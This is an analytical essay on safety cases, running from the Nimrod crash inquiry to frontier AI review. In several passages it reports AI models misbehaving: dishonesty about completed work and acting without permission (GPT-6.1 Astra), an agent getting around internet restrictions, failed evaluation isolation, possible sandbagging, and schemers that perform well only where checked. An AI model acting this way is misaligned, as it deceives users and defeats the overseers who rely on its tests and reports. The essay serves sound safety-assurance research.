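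Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reports that BAE Systems responded to the Review by saying that the cause of the accident would never finally be determined. This is fair about the source of the fuel, since most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could study it, but the criticisms of the safety case do not depend on where the fuel came from. Hugh Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, notes that the inquiry had no statutory powers and sat in the ministry's own premises with some of the ministry's staff. He still considers its independence beyond doubt because of its conclusions and because it named those at fault.

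### What a proper review could have found

Even a basic claim-by-claim check, with no understanding of the whole aircraft, would have stopped the Nimrod case. The case would have failed under a strict rule because 40% of its hazards were still open. A reviewer who asked for the evidence behind each rating would have challenged the "Tolerable" given to hazard H73. Haddon-Cave found many factual errors in the reports, and he criticised QinetiQ for not checking that they contained evidence that the risks were under control.

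Other problems were visible only to someone who considered several things together. A refuelling specialist might accept that a little fuel sometimes overflows, and a specialist in air systems might accept a hot duct. The combination was dangerous because both were in the same part of the aircraft, where nothing would put out a fire. The safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression. It also had to account for how the aircraft had changed since it was designed. The RAF had been flying its Nimrods much harder since the late 1990s while repeatedly postponing their retirement, and the ageing aircraft were becoming more difficult to maintain.

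In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". A reviewer who goes through a hazard list and treats each rating as settled has no particular reason to look at new incident reports, so somebody also has to check whether the list still describes the aircraft's hazards.

The belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway was a judgement about the whole aircraft, and it was wrong. Nobody had to defend it, because it never had to appear in the safety case as a claim with evidence. If the safety case had included the claim that 30 years of flying showed the fire risk to be low, a reviewer could have asked for how much of that time the aircraft had been fitted with the refuelling equipment. In this case, decomposing the argument would have been a good way to test a holistic impression.

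### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave uses the phrase "paper safety" for documents that reassure people without making anything safer. He points out that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard much the same complaints several years earlier. One witness, a former railway inspector, said that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

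Tim Kelly, one of the York safety engineers, described seven traps in his 2008 article "Are Safety Cases Working?". Kelly thought the biggest was treating the document as the goal instead of a convincing argument. In an "apologetic" safety case, the developer explains away known faults because a redesign would cost too much. Some cases contain impressive-looking routine detail but no argument, while others are shelved and never opened again. Kelly also warned that colourful diagrams make the people who draw them and the people who read them overconfident.

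Another of his traps is particularly relevant to claim-by-claim review. A diagram may contain the claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to a hazard log. The log's entries may be much less clear-cut than the claim suggests. Even when the claim is true, the word "identified" excludes every hazard nobody has thought of. A reviewer could therefore correctly pass the claim without learning anything about whether the log is complete.

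Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", to remind people that they are about managing risk and should not assume safety. He also wanted them to be short and written in-house, with a major role for front-line staff.

### Fallacies in published safety arguments

Haddon-Cave and Kelly describe failures they had seen or investigated but do not count how often these occur. In their 2006 paper *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues tried to count how often errors of reasoning occur. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers independently marked all the reasoning that seemed faulty in each argument, then agreed on a combined list.

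| Safety argument | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Combined list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a single system | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The combined lists contain 45 fallacies. Judging by the totals, only about eight of them appear on both reviewers' lists. Part of the difference arises because Reviewer A stopped marking one recurring inference in the first argument after the first few times. But the reviewers also disagreed about more basic matters, such as which passages in the first argument used language misleadingly. Each found two, with no overlap. A careful reader working claim by claim can evidently miss much of what another would find.

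The first argument repeatedly used evidence that had little to do with the claim it was meant to support. For example, one claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of the four premises for this claim stated only that someone had specified various aspects of the training. That does not show that the design was any good, and no warrant connected those premises to the claim.

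The whole-airspace argument was that the airspace is safe because each region is safe. It omitted handovers of aircraft from a controller in one region to a controller in the next, which could be unsafe even if every region followed its own rules. Greenwell and colleagues call this error fallacious composition.

The waste-storage argument was much better. Its claim was that the clay would remain stable enough for at least ten million years. However, the analysis of whether people might disturb the site covered only what they could do with present-day technology or moderate improvements on it. Greenwell and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to avoid, but future inventions could make the analysis irrelevant.

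These results are weak evidence of how common fallacies are in safety cases generally, because the sample was small and not random. Two of the three arguments were preliminary, and the reviewers read only the diagrams for those two. The reviewers judged the reasoning but did not assess whether the systems were safe.

Greenwell and colleagues then drew up a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for, starting from five general lists by other writers. They grouped the fallacies into eight categories, such as circular reasoning, unsupported assertions and the omission of key evidence. They left out wishful thinking, since an author is unlikely to write that something is true because they want it to be. They also assumed that safety arguments do not contain deliberate deception. Something close to wishful thinking shaped the Nimrod case, and Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had concealed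 the number of open hazards. A reviewer who looks only for errors in the text of an argument would find neither problem.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises a more fundamental objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe, and objects that this goal itself encourages confirmation bias. A capable engineer can find some evidence that almost any system is safe, and someone whose job is to collect that evidence will tend to overlook evidence that the system is unsafe. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among four common criticisms of the approach, along with a lack of guidance on how to build a good argument.

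Leveson would therefore have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, so that their normal bias leads them to look for hazards. Haddon-Cave's findings support her diagnosis. He called military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies because their authors argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe. Kelly and John McDermid, another York engineer, advised him that authors should argue that the risks are under control, since no system is completely safe.

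In the reversed task, a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has a fatal flaw. If the search would find 90% of such flaws, finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 2%. If it would find only 30%, the estimate should fall only to about 15%. A team that believed the system was safe anyway would probably search badly and then truthfully report that it had found no problem. The reversal also helps only if somebody reads the result. BAE Systems' reports already listed many unresolved hazards, but the people who approved them did not read carefully enough to notice.

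Leveson also claims that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, calls this a bold statement. Such rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any regulation. Britain also introduced offshore safety cases in response to a disaster, so a bad record may have led to the safety cases rather than resulted from them.

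The Nimrod loss gives only limited support to a similar claim. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which staff write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. It states that the accident report cited safety cases as a major contributor to the Nimrod loss. Haddon-Cave did think that bad safety cases had become dangerous because they gave people false confidence. But the flaws in the Nimrod's design were much older than its safety case, and he described the case as the best opportunity to find them. He wanted to reform safety cases and called them invaluable when used properly.

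### What safety-case engineers reply

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins respond to Leveson in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020). They reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, and point out that the researchers who established the modern method at York and Adelard wanted the case to develop along with the system. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

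Because there is so little evidence that safety cases work, Habli and his co-authors think the useful question is whether they work better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances. Regulators could spend the same money on detailed technical rules, for instance, and nobody has good evidence about most other safety activities either. Habli and his co-authors want researchers to test competing explanations of how safety cases affect what engineers do, including some in which safety cases do harm.

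Feakins and colleagues think that the AI field's habit of assembling safety cases at deployment could lead to paper safety. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected that writing a safety case would harm researchers' thinking, and that they would do better to collect evidence about risks. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is mainly a way to collect such evidence from the start of development.

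The Nimrod safety case fits this explanation well. It was written about 30 years after the first aircraft entered service, when any serious fault would have been expensive to correct. McDermid and Kelly had warned against trying to reconstruct the safety case that engineers should have written during development.

Starting early doesn't guarantee a sound argument, though. Two of the arguments that Greenwell and colleagues studied predated the planned changes to European airspace, and those two contained 43 of the 45 fallacies. Starting early did give the authors a chance to correct these errors before any aircraft depended on the arguments. But it doesn't remove the bias that concerns Leveson, and a team that has spent years on a design may be even less willing to find fault with it.

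Money and staffing also matter. *XV230 Chapter 13* quotes a 1998 report that warned of low staffing, declining experience and overstretch in the Nimrod force, and Haddon-Cave found that managers had not done enough about these problems. A team under that pressure could produce a poor safety case at any stage, and could probably also produce a poor argument that the aircraft was unsafe.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers of AI systems read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But the ministry was considering Haddon-Cave's proposal to replace safety cases with risk cases, so its decision is weak evidence about whether adding a risk case written by someone other than the developer would help.

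### How each kind of judgement fails

The table sorts the failures by the kind of judgement they mislead.

| Judgement | Failure | Documented instance |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | Fluency: a smooth presentation passes for a sound argument | BAE Systems presented the Nimrod work as complete, and the audience believed it |
| Holistic | Deference: reviewers rely on someone else's competence | QinetiQ approved reports that it had not read |
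| Holistic | A conclusion fixed in advance | The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway |
| Decomposed | Missing hazards | The Nimrod case did not cover the lack of fire suppression |
| Decomposed | Missing warrants | Specifying a training programme counted as evidence that its design was valid |
| Decomposed | Lost interactions | The airspace argument left out handovers between regions |
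| Decomposed | Claims that pass only as narrowly worded | The waste store was secure against people with roughly present-day technology |

All three examples of holistic failure come from the Nimrod, partly because such failures are harder to detect. A reader can find a missing warrant in a published argument, but discovering that an adviser approved reports without reading them usually takes an inquiry with access to witnesses and records. Holistic failures may therefore be underreported.

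Fluency is the least certain explanation, because nobody knows whether a clumsier presentation would have led people who had not read the reports to ask more questions. The experiments in which the order of evidence changed mock jurors' verdicts better support the claim that presentation matters.

The two kinds of judgement are not strictly separate either. Both of Greenwell and colleagues' reviewers noticed the missing handovers while reading a diagram, because they checked the step from the individual regions to the whole airspace as well as the claim about each region. A reviewer who checks only the individual claims would miss the omission.

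Claims about a system's boundary need the same attention, since people who test one side of a boundary often assume without checking that the boundary holds. In 2026, some evaluations of AI models relied on isolating the models from outside systems, and the isolation failed.

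## When is it reasonable to accept a case whose claims cannot all be checked?

Evaluators who rely on a model's isolation without testing it are trusting the people who set it up. Engineers and regulators trust each other in this way all the time, since no aircraft would ever fly if one person had to check every claim about it first. This gives a simple argument for accepting an AI safety case that contains unchecked claims:

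1. No reviewer checks every claim in a large engineering case.
2. Anyone who accepts such a case therefore relies partly on trust.
3. It can be reasonable to trust people without seeing their evidence.
4. AI developers deserve this trust about as much as other engineers do.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. Even DeepMind's case, a single research paper, took about four person-months to review. The third premise has a well-known defence in philosophy. Most of the problems are with the fourth premise.

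### Believing on someone else's evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argues that these beliefs can still be rational, because if A has good evidence for a claim, and B has good reasons to think so, then B has good reasons to believe the claim too. B's reasons are about A, for instance that A is competent and has done the necessary research, and they add nothing to the evidence for the claim itself.

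Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent roughly 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then searched millions of photographs and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how the team got a particular number in the paper. If knowing a result required checking all the evidence for it oneself, nobody would know what this experiment found.

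But Hardwig also says that a chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence. Trust can help a safety case reviewer who lacks access, expertise or time, because someone else may have what she lacks, but it can't help with a claim that no adequate test can settle. If nobody can tell whether Gemini 2.5 Pro failed DeepMind's awareness tests because it was sandbagging, a reviewer who trusts DeepMind completely still has no good reason to rule out sandbagging.

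### Do AI developers deserve the same trust?

Hardwig thinks a layperson should usually defer to experts, but he allows exceptions because an expert may have an interest in the outcome, refuse to admit a mistake, or give in to pressure from colleagues. Laypeople have to worry about this more than fellow experts do, because fellow experts can test the argument themselves.

An AI developer has an interest in almost every release. So does an aircraft manufacturer, so an interest alone can't rule out trust, but a reviewer needs evidence that it hasn't shaped the verdict. Some of the evidence about OpenAI suggests that it has. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth before safety. These are one side's allegations. According to Tom's Hardware's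 *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, David Robinson, who had worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, argued when he left that the company fixes problems only after they emerge.

Robinson also compared AI with aviation and nuclear engineering, which learned from hundreds of incidents. AI developers now have small failures to learn from too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had not captured, and that it noticed when staff used a long-running model internally. The company paused access, built new evaluations from what it had seen, and then restored limited access. Aviation improved in much the same way. Such incidents can teach developers a lot about whether their monitoring and isolation work, but much less about whether a model would cause severe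 harm if it had a rare opportunity. Collecting a large sample of those cases would be too dangerous.

The systems also change too quickly for a track record to build up. Less than a month after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, it withdrew the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the new model did worse than the old one on alignment tests. It was more often dishonest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Anyone who trusted the new version because the old one behaved well would have been mistaken. But OpenAI's own tests found the problem before release, which is a reason to trust its testing.

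So the fourth premise is too general. A reviewer can reasonably trust a developer about some things, such as whether it ran a test and recorded the result, but much less about others, for which she needs some substitute for checking every claim.

### Checking a random sample

An auditor who can't check every invoice checks some at random, and a reviewer could treat claims the same way. Take a case with 200 claims, of which she checks 30, and assume that she always recognises a bad claim when she checks it. If there is one bad claim, the chance that it is among the 170 she doesn't check is

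170/200 = 0.85

If there are ten bad claims, the chance that she misses all of them is

(170/200) × (169/199) × … × (161/191) ≈ 0.19

The same 30 checks therefore have an 81% chance of finding at least one of ten bad claims but only a 15% chance of finding a single fatal one. For a 95% chance, she would have to check 51 claims in the first situation and 190 in the second.

Sampling is therefore a good way to catch widespread carelessness. About 40% of the hazards in BAE Systems' work on the Nimrod were still open, so a random check of five would have had about a 92% chance of finding an open one. But sampling gives little protection against one serious mistake in careful work. A reviewer who thinks there is a 20% chance that a case contains exactly one fatal error should still put that chance at about 17.5% after 30 checks find nothing wrong.

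A reviewer can do better than sampling alone by first checking the claims that matter most to the conclusion. If 20 of the 200 claims are essential to it and most of the others are not, she should check those 20 before sampling the rest. To identify them she has to understand how the whole argument works, so reading the whole case is useful even if she wants to rely on separate checks. If all 200 are essential, this method doesn't help. She should also choose the sample after the developer has submitted the case, so that the developer can't take special care over the claims it expects her to check.

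A more basic difficulty is that she can sample only the claims she can check. Suppose that ten of the 200 concern what a model could do if it were hiding its abilities, and that nobody has an adequate test for them. Her sample cannot include these ten, and the other 190 do not represent them, because a developer's claims are more likely to be true when somebody can test them.

### When a counter-case fails

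An independent team that tries to build a counter-case is looking for a single fatal flaw, which a random sample of claims would probably miss. If the team fails, the reviewer has some reason for confidence in the case. That reason is stronger if the team would have been likely to succeed against an unsound case.

How much a team's failed challenge supports a safety case also depends on how hard the team's task was. Arguing that a developer has not adequately shown a system to be safe is usually much easier than arguing that the system is dangerous, so a competent team's failure at the easier task is better evidence for the case. But a task can be so easy that every team succeeds, as with Barrett and colleagues' objections to relying on tests alone, and then the result can't help a regulator tell a good case from a bad one. A challenge is most informative when sound cases are much more likely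 than unsound ones to survive it.

A second review team is most useful when it can see evidence the first could not, and it adds little if the developer withholds the same documents from both.

OpenAI's arrangements with outside assessors show how much the terms of access can matter. In September 2026, Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims they are to assess:

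- Training did not reward the model for subversion, meaning covert work against its developer's intentions.
- Strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told reporters that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. She thinks these conversations matter because they reveal an assessor's blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers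 worry it won't be enough* (2026).

These limits make Apollo less likely to find a hidden flaw, so a favourable report would be weaker evidence. But Apollo can tell readers which questions it could not assess and how redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Readers can then judge roughly how much weight to give a favourable report.

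### Judging the process instead

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines a piece of work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check the physics or ask who wrote it and how. Most people do some of both, and they rely more on the process when they are less able to judge the output.

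Checking a safety case's claims and reading its whole argument are both output-focused. A process-focused reviewer would ask who wrote the case, whether anyone inside the company could have stopped it, and how the company's earlier predictions turned out. METR did something like this when it interviewed an Anthropic employee about the company's written assurances.

Carlsmith developed the distinction to study whether people can safely hand research on AI alignment to AI systems. He thinks people are good at evaluating work they can score numerically, and fairly good at evaluating experimental science. Their record is much weaker on what he calls conceptual research, where they can only think and argue and never see the answer. He counts safety cases as at least partly conceptual because they require combining very different kinds of evidence into one accurate estimate of risk. He also doubts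 that splitting up the work would always solve the problem. A large team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate a new result in string theory, even if each judged only a small part.

If Carlsmith is right, reviewers are worst at judging the output at the point where a safety case reaches its overall verdict. Evidence about the process would then be especially valuable. But a reviewer can learn how reliable a process is only where she can check its results, and she has to assume that it is equally reliable elsewhere. If a developer correctly predicted, for ten earlier models, how often its monitors would miss a planted attack, she has good reason to believe its prediction for the eleventh. She has much less reason to believe the same team's claim that the model is not scheming, because nobody has ever been able to check whether such claims are right.

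The assumption is riskier still when AI systems write the case. People can often tell that a human colleague is trying to do good work. Carlsmith thinks similar evidence about an AI system may be harder to get. A scheming system could do excellent work wherever people check it, so that they will trust the work they can't check.

The available evidence about developers' processes is mixed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk-management standards for AI and for high-risk industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and concluded that the frameworks fall short. These scores mainly concern what companies have written down, so they may not reflect how carefully a company follows its framework.

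OpenAI has since proposed more specific rules for training. Several senior managers would review the safety case for each training run, and any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the company wants developers to keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. An outside reviewer could check whether the records exist and whether anybody has used the veto. But the managers with a veto all work for the same company, and pressure to release a model could affect all of them.

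The Nimrod safety case also had an impressive process on paper. Evaluating the process is a useful substitute for checking claims only if someone checks whether people carried out the steps.

### Is it easier to justify rejection?

All three substitutes leave some claims unverified, so a regulator might adopt a rule that a reading of the whole case can justify rejecting it but never accepting it. One flaw may be enough to defeat an argument, but failing to find a flaw does not show that there is none. A reader who rejects the case can also point to the flaw, which others can check without repeating her work, whereas a report that everything looks fine gives them nothing specific to check.

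Reading a whole safety case is a good way to find a flaw, but the flaw is what justifies rejecting the case. A reader's judgement is as hard to check when she rejects a case only because it feels unconvincing as when she accepts one because it feels convincing. Since the developer has the burden of proof, a regulator can reasonably delay approval because of a vague doubt, but she should then try to turn the doubt into a specific defeater so that the developer knows what to fix.

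A single flaw also defeats a safety case only if the conclusion depends on the flawed claim. For example, a mistake in DeepMind's evidence about stealth would not affect the branch about awareness. Even if a mistake defeats the whole argument, the model may still be safe. METR thought Claude Opus 4.6 was safe even though the staff survey was inadequate.

A whole-case reading could in principle justify acceptance if the reviewers had a good enough record. If a group of reviewers had rejected all 300 practice cases they read for unsafe models, their rate of wrongly accepting such cases could still, statistically, be as high as 1%. If one in ten real cases concerned an unsafe model, and the reviewers accepted all the safe ones, up to about one in 900 of the models they accepted would be unsafe. That may be good enough for a chatbot that answers questions about train times. It can't establish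 that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in ten million per year, and no group of AI reviewers has even this record. Acceptance is harder to justify than rejection because the stakes are high and feedback is scarce, so the difference could shrink for less dangerous systems or if reviewers had more practice.

Delaying the overall verdict until the separate assessments are complete would fit this rule well, since reviewers could still raise objections after an early reading without settling the outcome.

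### Refusing a model has costs too

A scientist who is unsure can wait, and Hardwig advises laypeople to suspend belief where the best experts disagree. But a regulator who waits is in effect refusing the model for now. People lose any benefits the model would have brought, and they may keep using an older model that is less safe. A less careful competitor may also gain customers and influence. So refusal needs a justification too, even if the safety case is incomplete.

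The comparison can be written as a rule. Let p₁ be the probability of a catastrophe if the regulator accepts the model, p₀ the probability if she refuses it, H the harm from the catastrophe and B the benefit that people would lose through refusal. If she cares only about expected outcomes, she should accept when

(p₁ − p₀) × H < B

Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm and accepting the case would bring $100 million of benefit. Accepting is then better as long as it raises the probability of a catastrophe by less than one in 10,000, which is a thousand times more lenient than a limit of one in ten million.

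This is a serious objection to a rule that rejects every incomplete case. But the regulator still needs to estimate how much risk the model adds, and the claims she can't check may determine that estimate. She can use the proposed rule to act on an estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate any better. The other probability, p₀, is also easy to abuse, since any developer can say that a worse company will go ahead if it doesn't. And the calculation lets benefits to the developer's customers offset danger to everyone else, which many people would not accept.

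The decision-maker can usually do more than accept or refuse the case. She could approve the model for fewer users or for a few months, or require safeguards that would work even if an unchecked claim were false. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 5 were meant to do this for known biological and chemical weapons. Each option makes the safety case depend less on claims nobody can check. Some disadvantages of refusal would also shrink if the same rules applied to everyone. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September 2026 as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with the ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

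### Greenblatt's case for reporting risk instead

Ryan Greenblatt doubts that a complete safety case is a realistic goal for the most dangerous systems. He gave companies less than a 20% chance of producing a "high-assurance" case if, within four years, they built AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Such a case is, roughly, an argument that others can audit and that puts the total chance of an existential catastrophe from a company's AI below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He also thought that no company would be likely to hold back on its own because it lacked one.

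One obstacle he saw was security, because a company would have to protect its model from theft by the most capable governments. Another was scheming. Even if all the evidence about a model looked favourable, which he thought unlikely, he would put the chance of scheming at around 3%. The company would then need a further argument that the risk was about twelve times lower. It might argue that it could keep a possibly scheming model under control, but he thought there was a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction would be infeasible without making the company uncompetitive.

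He also distinguishes evidence that would convince an expert that a model is safe from an argument that an auditor could check. He thinks it may be considerably easier to convince an expert who has spent a long time with all the evidence than to produce such an argument. So holistic confidence might be possible when a high-assurance case is not. But outsiders would then have to rely on the expert, and would again need to consider her interests and track record.

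Greenblatt would rather have researchers analyse the risk, look for evidence of danger that other people can understand, and find out which safety techniques work best. He worries about tests that would support a safety case if a model passed but would change nobody's behaviour if it failed. He thinks a less demanding case, for a risk below 5%, is more achievable, but he expects it to do about as much good as an ordinary risk analysis. He would not necessarily want a company to pause if it were notably more responsible than its rivals, since it could use its AI to reduce the dangers they create. He expects the less responsible companies to reason the same way about themselves.

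Advocates of safety cases have several answers. Feakins and colleagues reply that building a case early produces the evidence Greenblatt wants. Buhl and colleagues define a safety case as limited in scope, so a developer can write one for a single deployment without settling every question about the company's future. Safety cases also give developers the burden of proof, whereas a report of evidence and risk estimates leaves open who has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. A bare estimate of 3% has the same weakness as the phrase "very low", because readers can't tell how its author reached it.

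If the estimate comes with its reasons, the two proposals look very similar on paper. They differ mainly over what should happen when the argument is incomplete. Advocates of safety cases want the deployment stopped if an argument is missing. Greenblatt expects companies to deploy anyway, and would prefer that they give an honest account of the danger when they do.

Events in 2026 have only partly tested this forecast. In September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The guidelines did not cover deployment. By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*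 (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases. This is more restraint than Greenblatt's argument would suggest, although OpenAI did not claim to have come close to meeting his 0.25% standard.

OpenAI's decisions that autumn also followed visible problems. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed the model was more deceptive, and paused training after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Greenblatt had expected that clear evidence of danger might lead some companies to act. Neither decision shows what a company would do if its tests found nothing wrong but it could not complete the argument that its model was safe.
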